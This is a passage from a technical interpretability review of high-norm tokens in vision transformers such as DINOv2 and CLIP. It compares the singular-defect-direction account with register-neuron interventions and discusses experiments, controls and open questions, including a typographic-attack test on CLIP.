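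The conflict with the probes is therefore smaller than it looks. The probes found global information at the output of the large and giant DINOv2 models, which have high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues selected their tokens from the small model, which has no separate high-norm group at its output. Their reconstruction scores suggest that these are a different kind of token. The autoencoders trained only on registers or only on high-norm tokens reached a cosine similarity of about 0.63. If the selected tokens had shared a nearly fixed direction, as high-norm tokens do in DINOv2-g, the autoencoder's constant term alone could have scored close to 1.

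Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only one layer of the Small models, and they plan to repeat the analysis on the Small, Base and Large models at layers 4, 8 and 11. Those layers are too early in the Large model, where Jiang and colleagues found that high norms first appear at layer 17.

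## Predicting the shared direction from the weights

Wang and colleagues used only DINOv2-g's weights to predict the direction that its high-norm tokens share. In their explanation, successive layers stretch a token along nearly the same line, so it becomes very long and points the same way whatever its initial value. The predicted direction is close to the measured one in the later layers. The explanation is less certain than that match, because it leaves out part of LayerNorm and doesn't predict which patches become high-norm.

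### Singular vectors and the power method

Multiplying a vector by a matrix M usually changes both its length and its direction. The singular value decomposition breaks this change into separate stretches. For any input x,

M x = σ_1 (v_1 · x) u_1 + σ_2 (v_2 · x) u_2 + …

The right singular vectors v_k of M are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the left singular vectors u_k are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. M maps each v_k to u_k multiplied by the singular value σ_k. By convention σ_1 is the largest singular value, so the leading left singular vector u_1 is the direction of the longest output that M can produce from an input of length one.

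The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same square matrix. Almost any starting vector turns toward the leading eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. If the stretch factor is greater than 1, the vector also grows without limit. Wang and colleagues compared high-norm tokens to this outcome.

Suppose a matrix stretches the first axis by 1.5 and the second by 1.02, and the starting vector is (0.1, 1), which lies almost along the second axis.

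| Applications | Vector | Length | Angle to the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 1) | 1.0 | 84° |
| 5 | (0.8, 1.1) | 1.3 | 55° |
| 10 | (5.8, 1.2) | 5.9 | 12° |
| 20 | (333, 1.5) | 333 | 0.3° |

After ten applications, the vector is almost six times as long and has turned most of the way to the first axis, but its second coordinate is slightly larger than at the start. Correctly predicting the direction therefore doesn't show that high-norm tokens lack image content.

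### Turning a layer into a matrix

A transformer layer isn't a matrix, so Wang and colleagues simplified it by assuming an input with only one token. The softmax then has a single score to normalize, so the attention weight is always 1 and the query and key matrices have no effect. Each head passes on the token's own value vector.

The remaining obstacle in the attention block is LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation, which Wang and colleagues ignored. What is left is a chain of linear maps:

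Attention(LN(x)) ≈ A x + b, with A = A_4 A_3 A_2 A_1 A_0

Here A_0 subtracts the mean of the coordinates and A_1 applies LayerNorm's learned scale. A_2 contains the value matrices of all heads, and A_3 maps their outputs back to the residual stream. A_4 multiplies each coordinate of a block's output by a learned factor, as DINOv2 does before adding the output to the residual stream. The vector b collects the constant terms.

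The MLP stays nonlinear even with one token. In DINOv2-g, its neurons compute

h(x) = silu(W_1 x + p_1) ⊙ (W_2 x + p_2)

where silu is a smooth function much like GELU and p_1 and p_2 are biases. Wang and colleagues drew 100,000 random vectors, computed h for each, and used least squares to find the matrix C_2 whose outputs came closest to these values. Combined with the linear maps before and after it, this gives MLP(LN(x)) ≈ C x + d.

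Each block adds its output to the token, so without the constants a whole layer becomes

E = (I + C)(I + A)

and layers 0 to i together become

G_i = E_i E_{i−1} … E_0

The leading left singular vector of G_i is the singular defect direction ν_i, the predicted direction of high-norm tokens after layer i. The power method applies the same matrix repeatedly, but here every layer has its own matrix, so one direction can dominate the product only if the directions that successive layers stretch roughly align.

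### How close the prediction comes

To measure the actual direction, Wang and colleagues averaged the directions of the high-norm tokens over 500 ImageNet images. They did this for each layer from 15 on, because the tokens don't clearly stand out in earlier layers.

The attention block of a single layer gives a rough prediction of the shared direction. The leading left singular vector of I + A was within 40 degrees of the measured direction at every layer after 19, and single-layer predictions from I + C and from E gave similar curves. The composed matrix G_i gave the best prediction, which was closer than the single-layer predictions from layer 15 to 19 and very close to the measured direction after layer 20.

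An angle of 40 degrees between the predicted and measured directions is too small to be a coincidence, because DINOv2-g's tokens have 1,536 coordinates. The cosine between two random directions in that space has a standard deviation of 1/√1536, or about 0.026, while the cosine of 40 degrees is 0.77, about 30 times as large. The match is still far from complete, since the predicted direction accounts for only 59 percent of the measured direction's squared length (cos² 40° ≈ 0.59).

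As a control, Wang and colleagues compared the patch tokens from one photograph of a villa with a random direction instead of the predicted one. The high-norm tokens appeared as isolated points at small angles to the predicted direction, but not to the random one.

This control is easy to pass. In the Large DINOv2 model, a few coordinates of high-norm tokens are far larger than the rest. If the same holds in DINOv2-g, any vector concentrated in those coordinates would also separate the high-norm tokens. A stricter control would use a direction derived from the weights by a simpler rule, such as one along the coordinates to which A_4 and its MLP counterpart give the largest factors. If that direction separated the tokens equally well, multiplying the matrices of all the layers would add little to the explanation.

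### Changing the singular values

If large singular values cause the high norms, reducing those values should make the high norms disappear. Wang and colleagues first tried this without any training. They decomposed the weight matrix of every linear layer in DINOv2-g, capped its singular values at 2.0, 1.5 or 1.3, and put the matrix back together.

In the two images shown, the high-norm tokens became fewer and their norms shrank as the clamping limit fell. At the lowest limit, the feature maps also seemed to lose their meaningful structure. The result agrees with the account but is weak evidence for it, because clamping weakens every linear layer at once, including stretches unrelated to ν_i, and would probably shrink any large output.

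Their second intervention was more selective. They fine-tuned DINOv2-g on 30,000 ImageNet images, which took about six hours on one GPU, and let training change only singular values. For each image, the procedure worked as follows:

1. Go through the layers in order and find the first one with at least three tokens that align unusually well with ν_i.
2. For each of these tokens, compute a weighted average of the 3 x 3 neighborhood around it, with less weight on tokens that also align with ν_i.
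3. Adjust the singular values in that layer and the ten before it, so that each token moves toward its average.

Training stopped once more than 75 percent of the last 500 images had fewer than three high-norm tokens in every layer. By that standard, the method removes most high-norm tokens, but nearly a quarter of the images could still have three or more in at least one layer.

The learned singular values were generally smaller than the original ones, and the largest changes were in layers 5 to 25. This range is only limited evidence of where the high norms arise, because the procedure partly determined it. High-norm tokens stand out from layer 15 on, and training could change layers at most ten before the first affected one, so layer 5 was the earliest it could change. The leading singular values changed much more than the others, which is more informative because training could have changed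 all of them.

Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the model could change during training. The table shows the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier on ImageNet and the segmentation score on ADE20k, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones.

| What training could change | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (original model) | 83.5% | 48.8 |
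| singular values and biases, all layers | 6.6% | 13.8 |
| singular values except in queries and keys, all layers | 80.1% | 45.5 |
| the same, 15 layers at a time | 82.8% | 49.9 |
| the same, 10 layers at a time | 83.5% | 51.1 |
| the same, 5 layers at a time | 83.5% | 50.6 |

With ten layers at a time, the chosen setting, classification stayed the same and segmentation improved by 2.3 points. So weakening these stretches need not cause the damage that clamping did. The collapse in the second row is harder to interpret, because that setting freed both the biases and the query and key matrices.

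The experiment shows that smaller singular values are enough to prevent high norms. It doesn't establish that large singular values caused the high norms, since the loss directly penalized high-norm tokens, and training other parameters might also have removed them. A comparison run that trained the same number of other parameters with the same loss would help to decide this.

### What LayerNorm does to the growth

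The most doubtful step in the derivation is ignoring LayerNorm's division. In the real network with one token, an attention block adds roughly A x/σ rather than A x, where σ is the standard deviation of the token's coordinates. At the last layer of DINOv2-g, σ averages about 1.5 for normal tokens and about 11 for high-norm tokens. The linear version overstates the block's contribution by about the same factors, so its error is largest for the high-norm tokens, which it is meant to explain.

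The two-dimensional example shows what this does. The stretches of 1.5 and 1.02 amount to keeping the vector and adding 0.5 times its first coordinate and 0.02 times its second. To imitate LayerNorm, we can compute the added part from the vector divided by its own length:

x ← x + (0.5 x_1, 0.02 x_2) / ‖x‖

| Applications | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (5.8, 1.2), angle 12° | (2.5, 1.2), angle 25° |
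| 20 | (333, 1.5), angle 0.3° | (7.3, 1.2), angle 10° |

With normalization, one application can add at most 0.5 to the length, so the vector grows steadily instead of exploding. It still turns toward the first axis, but more slowly. The linear account can therefore predict the direction correctly while mispredicting the growth.

Experiments on language models confirm that limiting a block's output reduces the largest activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a seven-billion-parameter language model and several variants. The largest activation reached 3,818 in the standard version, which normalizes only the input of each block. It fell to 520 when they also normalized each block's output, and the model predicted text slightly better.

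The same study casts doubt on the least-squares fit of the MLP. In a variant that replaced each MLP with a single linear layer, large activations still arose, but they built up gradually over many layers and peaked at 688. That resembles the process Wang and colleagues describe. MLPs of the SwiGLU type, which DINOv2-g also uses, concentrated the growth in a single step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this step in LLaMA2-7B, an existing language model. For a token that triggers it, the MLP's output in the affected coordinates is approximately

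output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x̃)²

where x̃ is the normalized token and s is a direction that these coordinates share. Doubling a token's alignment with s quadruples the output, whereas a linear map would only double it. Random vectors in a space of this size hardly ever align with s, so a fit to random inputs contains almost no examples of the strong response. If DINOv2-g's MLPs work in a similar way, C misses much of what they do to high-norm tokens.

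A crude linear approximation can still capture some of what a block does. In *SiNGER*, a method for training small vision transformers to imitate large ones, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) adopt the singular-defect account but approximate a block by its MLP alone. They had found that the MLP's second weight matrix amplified patch tokens more than any other part of the block at both depths they examined. They dropped the GELU and the biases, which leaves the product of the MLP's two weight matrices.

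To test this shortcut, they used it to find directions in which changing the input should hardly affect the block's output. They compared these with directions from the Jacobian, the matrix of the block's exact rates of change at a given input. Shifting the input along the shortcut's directions gave an output with a cosine similarity of 0.979 to the original, compared with 0.956 for the Jacobian's directions. The shortcut is therefore good enough for finding these directions, which depend on the smallest singular values, but the test doesn't cover the largest ones, which determine the singular defect direction.

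### A direction without a location

Every patch passes through the same matrices, yet only about 2 percent of DINOv2-g's tokens become high-norm. In the linear account, this difference can only come from how the tokens differ before the first layer. Apart from constant terms, a token's component along ν_i after layer i is σ_1 (v_1 · x), where x is the token before the first layer and σ_1 and v_1 belong to G_i. At the last layer, this component is about 434 for an average high-norm token. For an average normal token, it can't exceed the token's entire norm, 57.6. High-norm tokens would therefore have to start with a component along v_1 at least 7.5 times as large as that of normal tokens.

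Wang and colleagues did not report this starting component. A difference of that size seems unlikely, because two neighboring patches of clear sky start with nearly the same vector, yet sometimes only one becomes high-norm. A nonlinear step that responds strongly to only a few tokens would explain this more easily, and Jiang and colleagues found a handful of MLP neurons that activate strongly at high-norm patches.

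Assuming a single token may cause less error than expected, at least on plain background. A patch of sky that attends mostly to other patches of sky receives an average of nearly identical value vectors, which is close to its own value vector, so attention acts on it much as it would on a lone token. This might help explain why high-norm tokens tend to appear in such areas, but it can't explain why most tokens there don't become high-norm.

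### The same method in language models

*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) extended the account to models that generate text. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. The single-token assumption therefore holds exactly for the first token, which is also the one that most consistently becomes high-norm.

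They still approximated each layer as linear and used the leading left singular vector as the predicted direction, but they computed it for each layer separately instead of composing all the layers up to that point. In LLaMA2-7B, token norms jump at layer 2 and fall again at layer 31. The predicted direction was 6.05 degrees from the measured one at layer 2 and 2.93 degrees at layer 31. The angles were large in the layers between, because these layers hardly change the high-norm tokens.

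Wang and colleagues note that the composed direction can be misleading about what the intermediate layers contribute. This also applies to their earlier result. If the last twenty layers of DINOv2-g only passed on a direction that had formed by layer 20, G_i would still match the measured direction at the end. The single-layer predictions suggest that these layers do more, since each prediction is within 40 degrees of the measured direction.

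The language-model study also covers two parts of the process missing from the original account. The first is what triggers the growth in norm. In layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, the MLP raised the average norm of first tokens from 3.49 to 932. When Wang and colleagues fed the MLP the right singular vectors of its linear approximation, only the leading one produced such an increase. Tokens in first position had a component of about 1.5 along this vector, while the same tokens in second position usually had a much smaller one. Removing this component just before the MLP prevented the high norms, but the model then produced random text.

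The weights can also help explain how the norm falls again. Singular values can't be negative, so they don't show whether a layer cancels a vector. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote the layer as I + R, where R is what the layer adds. If the layer turns a high-norm token x into a short one, then x + R x ≈ 0, so R x ≈ −x, and the token must lie close to an eigenvector of R with a negative eigenvalue. They found such an eigenvector in layer 31.

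They say that norms rise and fall suddenly in language models but grow gradually in vision transformers, which is true of at most some vision transformers. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues saw the largest patch norm jump at the MLP of layer 17 and drop in the last layer, so the revised method may suit this model better than the original one. We could check this by computing the leading right singular vector of the layer 17 MLP and testing whether patches about to become high-norm have a large component along it.

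Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also located the start of the growth in a single layer, layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. They attribute it to the MLP and the normalization before it, whose learned scale amplifies the first token more than the others. The linear account includes this learned scale, in A_1 and its counterpart in the MLP, and omits only the normalization's division by the token's size.

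The deeper cause is still unknown. Wang and colleagues suspect that it is related to restricting attention to earlier tokens, because they found no high-norm tokens in BERT and similar language models, which lack this restriction. Vision transformers also lack it but still develop high-norm tokens, so the restriction can't be a general requirement.

Another finding from language models challenges the idea of repeated stretching itself. According to *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), the weight matrices of later layers barely respond to the coordinates with massive activations, yet every layer continues to add to them. In the power method, each step enlarges the previous step's output, so each block must respond to that output. A block that doesn't respond to these coordinates can only add an amount that doesn't depend on their current size. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that attention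 keys do depend on these coordinates, so the evidence is mixed even for language models.

For DINOv2-g, the weights alone could show whether repeated stretching can explain the growth in the layers after 15. If ν_i · (A ν_i) and ν_i · (C ν_i) are clearly positive in those layers, with A and C taken from the layer after ν_i, the blocks respond to the component along ν_i by adding more of it. If both are near zero, repeated stretching can't explain the growth, even though the predicted direction is accurate.

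## Register neurons and the choice of patch

The linear account predicts the direction of high-norm tokens but not which patches they come from. Jiang and colleagues identified the neurons that give patch tokens high norms. When they activated those neurons at patches they chose, the high norms moved to those patches. This is the best causal evidence so far on how high-norm tokens form, but it explains much less about why they form at particular patches.

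### Where the norm rises

Jiang and colleagues looked for the block that produces the high-norm tokens by recording the largest patch norm after each attention and MLP block, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. High norms appeared after the MLP of layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and after the MLP of layer 17 in DINOv2-L. For DINOv2-g, Darcet and colleagues report the layer but not whether the high norms appear after its attention block or its MLP.

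| Model | Layers | Where high norms appear | Share of the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP Base | 12 (0 to 11) | MLP of layer 6 | 58% |
| DINOv2-L | 24 (0 to 23) | MLP of layer 17 | 75% |
| DINOv2-g | 40 | around layer 15 | 38% |

There is no common depth, either in layers or as a share of the network.

If a token's norm rises from a to b across the MLP, the MLP must have added a vector at least b − a long. So the extra length in OpenCLIP and DINOv2-L comes from the MLP. But LayerNorm gives the MLP an input of about the same length for every token, so a long output must result from the pattern of the token's coordinates. An earlier attention block may have produced that pattern while adding hardly any length itself, so the measurements don't rule out a role for attention.

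In both models, the largest attention weight from [CLS] to any patch rose just after the norms did. This order suggests that whatever increases the token's norm also increases [CLS]'s attention to it.

### A handful of neurons

Jiang and colleagues next examined the neurons in the MLP where the norms rise. They took the highest-norm patch and a random normal patch from each of the 1,000 images, then averaged each neuron's activation separately for the two kinds of patch.

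The MLP in layer 6 of the OpenCLIP model has 3,072 neurons. Their average activations formed a fairly symmetric distribution at normal patches. At high-norm patches, most average activations were near zero, and fewer than 10 neurons were consistently very active. In layer 17 of DINOv2-L, fewer than 25 of the 4,096 neurons were consistently very active at high-norm patches. The distribution in that layer was skewed at normal patches too, so skew alone doesn't distinguish them from high-norm patches.

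The comparison used only the highest-norm patch of each image, but when Jiang and colleagues mapped the activations of individual neurons over whole images, each neuron fired at all the high-norm patches and almost nowhere else. They published such maps for only a few neurons and images, so the maps are weaker evidence than the averages.

*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and language, writes the effect of these neurons on a background token as an equation. In the notation used here, with R for the set of register neurons,

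x ← x + Σ_{r∈R} GELU(u_r · x) w_r

The paper calls this a proposition but bases it on observations by Jiang and colleagues and by Darcet and colleagues, not on new measurements. The equation also leaves out LayerNorm, so, like the linear account, it overstates how much a high-norm token grows.

The equation is still useful for seeing how so few neurons can produce such a long vector. If h_r is the activation of neuron r, the squared length of what the neurons add together is

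‖Σ h_r w_r‖² = Σ h_r² ‖w_r‖² + Σ_{r≠s} h_r h_s (w_r · w_s)

Suppose ten neurons each add a vector of length 20. If the vectors are all perpendicular to each other, their pairwise dot products are zero and the total has length √10 × 20 ≈ 63. If they all point the same way, the total has length 200. The total length therefore depends heavily on the directions of the neurons' output weights.

In the abstract of the conference version, Jiang and colleagues also announce a simple mathematical model that reflects the behavior of register neurons and high-norm tokens.

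### How the detection works

To find register neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues use a short procedure:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose token norm exceeds a cutoff.
2. For every neuron up to a chosen layer, average the activation over the marked patches of each image, then over all images.
3. Rank the neurons by this average and keep the top k.

| Model | Neurons in the model | Layers searched | Norm cutoff | Neurons kept |
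|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP Base | about 37,000 | 0 to 5 | 75 | 10 |
| DINOv2-L | about 98,000 | 0 to 17 | 150 | 45 |

For another model, the Large CLIP image encoder inside the vision-language model LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, they kept 100 of about 100,000 neurons.

In OpenCLIP, the search stops one layer before the norms rise, so the ten neurons it finds are in earlier layers than the ones that stood out in layer 6. They fire at the patches that will later have high norms. In DINOv2-L, the search includes layer 17 itself. Jiang and colleagues say they don't intervene in layers 0 to 11 of that model, so all 45 neurons must be in layers 12 to 17.

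The procedure only identifies candidate register neurons. It ranks neurons by their activation at high-norm patches without checking other patches, so a neuron that is very active everywhere would also rank high. It also ignores the output weights. A neuron adds a vector of length |h_j| ‖w_j‖, so a moderately active neuron with a large output weight vector may add more than a very active one with a small vector. The number of neurons to keep is a setting, so the figures of 10, 45 and 100 are not measurements of how many register neurons a model has. Testing whether the chosen neurons create high-norm tokens requires changing their activations.

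### Moving a high-norm token

The intervention changes the register neurons' activations while the network processes an image. It takes each register neuron's highest activation across all tokens, assigns that value to a patch the experimenter chooses, and sets the neuron to zero at every other token. If a neuron's activations at four patches were 0.1, 8, 7.5 and 0, and the first patch was the target, they would become 8, 0, 0 and 0. The network computes everything else as usual.

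Jiang and colleagues chose a random patch in each image. At the last layer, they measured the norm of this patch, the highest norm of any other patch, and the attention of [CLS] to each. The chosen patch became high-norm and received high attention from [CLS], while both values stayed low for the other patches. The same happened in DINOv2-L. They could also choose several patches at once, and in one example they arranged the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

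The target patch was chosen at random, so it often didn't resemble its neighbors. A patch therefore doesn't have to be redundant to become high-norm once the register neurons fire there. Redundancy can only matter earlier, by influencing where they fire. This narrows the question to what a few neurons in the middle of the network respond to, rather than what is special about the final vector of a patch of sky.

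In OpenCLIP, the high-norm patch is determined before layer 6, where the norms rise. When Jiang and colleagues changed activations only in layer 5 and earlier, the unmodified layer 6 neurons also fired at the new patch. The early neurons evidently add something to the token that the later neurons respond to. The sudden jump in norm at layer 6 may therefore be the last step of a process that starts with much smaller changes.

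Comparing the neurons' weights could confirm this chain. The response of neuron j in layer 6 to the output of an earlier neuron k is proportional to u_j · (γ ⊙ w_k), where γ is the learned scale of the LayerNorm in between (ignoring LayerNorm's mean subtraction and division by σ). If this product is large and positive for the register neurons and near zero for other pairs, the early neurons trigger the later ones directly. If not, the signal must pass through the attention or MLP blocks between them.

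The result also shows that [CLS] attends to the new patch only because the register neurons fired there, so the high attention does not cause the high norm. Since LayerNorm removes differences in norm before the next attention block, the attention must depend on the pattern that the neurons write into the token.

### Random neurons as a control

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment in OpenCLIP with random neurons to check whether almost any large disturbance in the middle of a network would give a token an unusually high norm. They chose as many neurons from each layer as it had register neurons. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a random patch, the patch's norm stayed low.

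But random neurons usually have much smaller activations than register neurons, which could explain the failure by itself. In a second control, Jiang and colleagues therefore gave each random neuron the highest activation of the corresponding register neuron. The patch's norm again stayed low. With the activations equal, the remaining difference is in the neurons' output weights.

Register neurons do differ from random neurons in their output weights. Jiang and colleagues plotted these weights, 768 per neuron, for four register neurons from layer 5 of OpenCLIP. The same few coordinates, such as 408 and 579, were large in all four, while random neurons showed no such pattern. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations always occur in the same few coordinates. If every register neuron adds a large amount to coordinates 408 and 579, these soon exceed all the others.

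The plots give absolute values, so they don't show whether the neurons push the coordinates in the same direction. Two neurons with weights of opposite sign would cancel. The intervention's success suggests they mostly reinforce each other.

The second control equalized the activations but not the lengths of the output weight vectors. A register neuron with a few very large coordinates may have a longer output weight vector than a random neuron, so the same activation would add a longer vector. One could test whether direction or length matters by rescaling each random neuron's contribution to the length of the register neuron's. I expect direction to matter more in OpenCLIP, because the early neurons seem to work by triggering others in layer 6, and a vector in an unrelated direction wouldn't do that however long it was.

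A more direct test would leave the neurons unchanged and add large values to coordinates 408 and 579 of a chosen token. If the token then behaved like any other high-norm token, large values in those coordinates would be enough to cause the behavior, and the register neurons would matter only because they write to those coordinates.

### Masking text inside CLIP

Researchers can also move high norms to test whether a high-norm token loses its local content. Linear probes had suggested such a loss in DINOv2-g, but the probes may have been better suited to normal tokens. Jiang and colleagues instead made patches high-norm and measured whether the network could still use the image content in them.

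They used photographs with misleading text. CLIP often classifies an object by the words written on it, so a mug with the word "guitar" on it may come out as a guitar. This is called a typographic attack. The test set, RTA-100, has about 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 classes with text written over them. The experiment went as follows:

1. A text-recognition program located the largest region of text in the photograph.
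2. The register neurons of OpenAI's CLIP model moved the high norms onto the patches in that region.
3. The image vector was compared with the text vectors of the true label and the misleading one. The attack succeeded if CLIP preferred the misleading label.

| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| original CLIP | 50.5% |
| text region filled with its mean color | 7.6% |
| high norms moved onto the text region | 7.5% |

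Making the patches high-norm protected CLIP just as well as painting over the text did. With about 1,000 photographs, a result near 7.5 percent has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the two methods' results are indistinguishable. Making the patches high-norm required changing only about 0.02 percent of the neurons, while painting over the text changed about 10 percent of the pixels.

The match is more informative because the two methods act at different times. Painting over the text removes it before the first layer, while the register neurons act inside the network, after attention has had some chance to spread the text's meaning to other tokens. The text did no more harm with the register neurons method, so little of its meaning can have spread by then. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the information in high-norm patches disappears from the model's computation and doesn't move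 elsewhere.

This is causal evidence that later layers can no longer use a token's local content, but the content may still be in the vector. When a few coordinates are very large, LayerNorm shrinks all the others. The shrunken coordinates then hardly affect the next block, but a probe might still recover something from them. That would reconcile this result with the position information that probes found in the high-norm tokens of DINOv2-g.

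Alternatively, so many artificial high-norm tokens may disrupt CLIP's ability to read text anywhere in the image. The text covered about a tenth of each photograph, several times the usual share of high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to move the high norms onto the same number of patches without text. If the attacks still succeeded about half the time under that control, the effect would be local.

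General damage to the image vector is a less likely explanation. If CLIP simply chose between the true and the misleading label, a ruined image vector would make it choose the misleading one about half the time. It did so only 7.5 percent of the time, so the information about the object must have survived.

The experiment forces high norms onto patches whose content matters. High-norm tokens normally arise mostly in plain areas of the image, where discarding a patch's local content would barely affect the training objective. This may be why training never removed them.

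### Two accounts of the origin

The register neurons and the singular defect direction are both explanations of where high-norm tokens come from, but they answer different questions.

| | Singular defect direction | Register neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
| Models | DINOv2-g | OpenCLIP, DINOv2-L, CLIP |
| Starting point | weights of all layers, treated as linear | neuron activations on images |
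| Main evidence | predicted direction matches the measured one | moving activations moves the high norms |
| Explains | why high-norm tokens share a direction | which tokens become long, given where the neurons fire |
| Leaves open | which patches become high-norm | why the neurons fire at those patches |

The evidence for register neurons is more clearly causal than Wang and colleagues' evidence. Jiang and colleagues changed a few activations without any training, predicted exactly where the high norms would go, and found that random neurons didn't have the same effect. Wang and colleagues also intervened, but their fine-tuning penalized high-norm tokens directly, so it doesn't isolate the cause. The very close match between their predicted and measured directions in DINOv2-g is only correlational evidence.

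Neurons can also better explain why so few patches become high-norm. A linear map preserves proportions, so two nearly identical tokens stay nearly identical relative to their size. A neuron can separate them if they fall on opposite sides of its threshold. If its input is −1 at one patch and 3 at another, GELU turns these into about −0.16 and 3.0, so the neuron is active almost only at the second patch. Repeating this over several layers could turn a modest difference into a very large one.

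The two accounts may well describe the same structure. The output weights w_j are the columns of the MLP's second matrix, and columns that point the same way give a matrix a large singular value in that direction. Take ten columns of length 1 and suppose that the cosine between any two is c. The largest singular value of these ten columns is then

σ_1 = √(1 + 9c)

With c = 0 it is 1, and with c = 0.8 it is about 2.9. Register neurons with the same large coordinates would therefore tend to pull the leading left singular vector toward those coordinates. On this reading, the singular vector summarizes the direction in which register neurons shift tokens, while the neurons' activations determine which tokens they shift.

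The two groups disagree more about how the growth happens. Wang and colleagues describe gradual stretching across many layers rather than a jump at a single MLP. Both descriptions could be right, since the groups studied different models. Jiang and colleagues mention Wang and colleagues' work only as an alternative to retraining that takes less compute, and don't compare the mechanisms.

DINOv2-L would suit this comparison because its 45 register neurons are already known. One could multiply each neuron's output weights by its average activation at high-norm patches, add up the results, and measure the angle between the sum and the singular defect direction after layer 17. A small angle would mean the two methods had found the same thing. Running the neuron search on DINOv2-g would show whether its slower growth also comes from a few neurons, perhaps spread over many layers.

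### What makes the neurons fire

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only neurons, and that attention layers and position embeddings may also contribute to high-norm tokens. Both are probably needed to explain why the register neurons fire at some patches and not others.

An MLP processes each token separately, so a register neuron can't compare a patch with its neighbors. It can only respond to what the token already contains. It may detect that the patch itself lacks detail. Plain patches usually have plain neighbors, so such a neuron would appear to respond to redundancy. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on neurons that signal the absence of features, which would suit this role. Alternatively, attention may have already brought information about the neighbors into the token.

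An image of wallpaper whose pattern repeats exactly once per patch could help show whether register neurons respond to a patch's plainness or to its similarity to its neighbors. Every patch would be detailed but identical to those around it. If the register neurons fired there, plainness could not be the trigger, and the neurons would have to depend on information from attention. A single plain patch surrounded by varied detail would test the opposite case.

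When Ro and colleagues shifted the crop of an image, CLIP's high-norm tokens often moved to other patches. This counts against the idea that a patch's own pixels alone determine whether its token has a high norm. The cause must be either the changed position embeddings or the new patches at the edges of the crop, which could affect the other patches only through attention.

In a uniformly gray image, only the position embeddings can cause some patch tokens to become high-norm and not others. Without them, all patch tokens start out identical. Each receives the same attention output and passes through the same MLP, so they remain identical at every layer, and either all of them become high-norm or none do. In a photograph of a clear sky, small differences between the pixels also distinguish the patches, but the position embeddings may still have a large influence. The vertical stripes that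 Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2 suggest that they do.

It would be useful to test the network on a uniform gray image while keeping the position embeddings. Every patch would have the same content, so the locations of any high-norm patches would show the effect of position alone.

By the earlier estimate, only about 5 percent of the patches in low-information areas become high-norm, and we also need to explain why the rest stay normal. The register neurons may have a high threshold. The patches might also compete, if the first tokens to change draw attention from the others and keep the register neurons from firing there. The published intervention can't show whether this happens, because it sets the neurons to zero at every other patch. It would be more informative to copy the activation to a new patch without removing it elsewhere. If the register neurons in later layers then stopped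 firing at the original patches, the patches would be competing.

Trained registers offer a different way to trigger the neurons. When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 with four registers, the high norms moved entirely into the registers. They also noticed, but did not explain, that the registers' norms looked "quantized", clustering at certain values, unlike the norms of the earlier high-norm patches. One explanation is that each register starts from the same learned vector in every image, so neurons that respond to that vector would have similar activations each time. A patch's pixels and neighbors vary between images, which would spread the norms out. If this is right, a network with registers needs no special test for redundancy, because it can learn to recognize a constant starting vector.

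Jiang and colleagues describe the role of register neurons as independent of the image, and they argue that nobody could discover them by correlating their activations with image features. The neurons' effect on a token doesn't depend on what the patch shows, but where they fire is less independent of the image, since high-norm tokens are more common in redundant areas. Someone searching for neurons that respond to plain background might well find some register neurons, though they would probably misjudge what the neurons do.

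The "lazy aggregation" hypothesis of Shi and colleagues offers a reason why training would favor background patches. Even if it is correct, register neurons must still respond to some signal in the tokens of those patches, and the hypothesis doesn't describe that signal.

Varma and colleagues plan to try to trace this signal with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the network with the activation from another run and measures what changes. They would start from changes in texture or from high-norm patches, compare them with patches of matched content, and follow the effects through the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLP blocks. Their present evidence shows only that the features of high-norm tokens are associated with texture. If they found a consistent path to those features, they could describe the mechanism that produces them.

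This work would bear on register neurons only if it used a model with a clear high-norm group, which the Small DINOv2 model of the first study lacks. The plan also includes tracking the rate of outliers through training, which will require an absolute cutoff instead of the proposed fixed percentile.

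## What high-norm tokens do for the network

Researchers can use register neurons to remove high norms as well as to move them. When Jiang and colleagues set these neurons to zero at every token of the Base OpenCLIP model, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. They describe this as a loss of about 20 percent, which is relative to the original accuracy. (In a zero-shot test, the model picks the category whose text vector best matches the image vector, with no extra training.) The high norms clearly do something useful in this model, but there are two competing accounts of what that is.

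### Memory or constant term

Darcet and colleagues hypothesize that networks use redundant tokens to "store, process and retrieve global information". If so, attention would write information about the whole image into these tokens in the middle layers and pass it to other tokens in later layers.

Sun and colleagues propose that high-norm tokens act as a bias, like the constant b in a linear layer Wx + b. In their account, the tokens receive a large share of attention and add nearly the same vector to every other token, whatever the image. An attention head could need such a constant because its attention weights must sum to one.

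Both accounts can explain why high-norm tokens favor plain background. Sun and colleagues suggest that language models keep their biases in tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation, because overwriting those tokens loses little information. Overwriting a patch of sky would also lose little, whether the network replaces it with a constant or with a summary of the image.

The accounts differ in what they predict for other experiments:

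| Experiment | Memory account | Bias account |
|---|---|---|
| remove the high norms | performance falls | performance falls |
| replace the tokens with their average over many images | performance falls | little change |
| exchange the tokens between images | performance falls | little change |
| train with a learned constant in attention | high-norm tokens still form | high-norm tokens disappear |
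| probe the tokens for image information | the probe finds it | no prediction |

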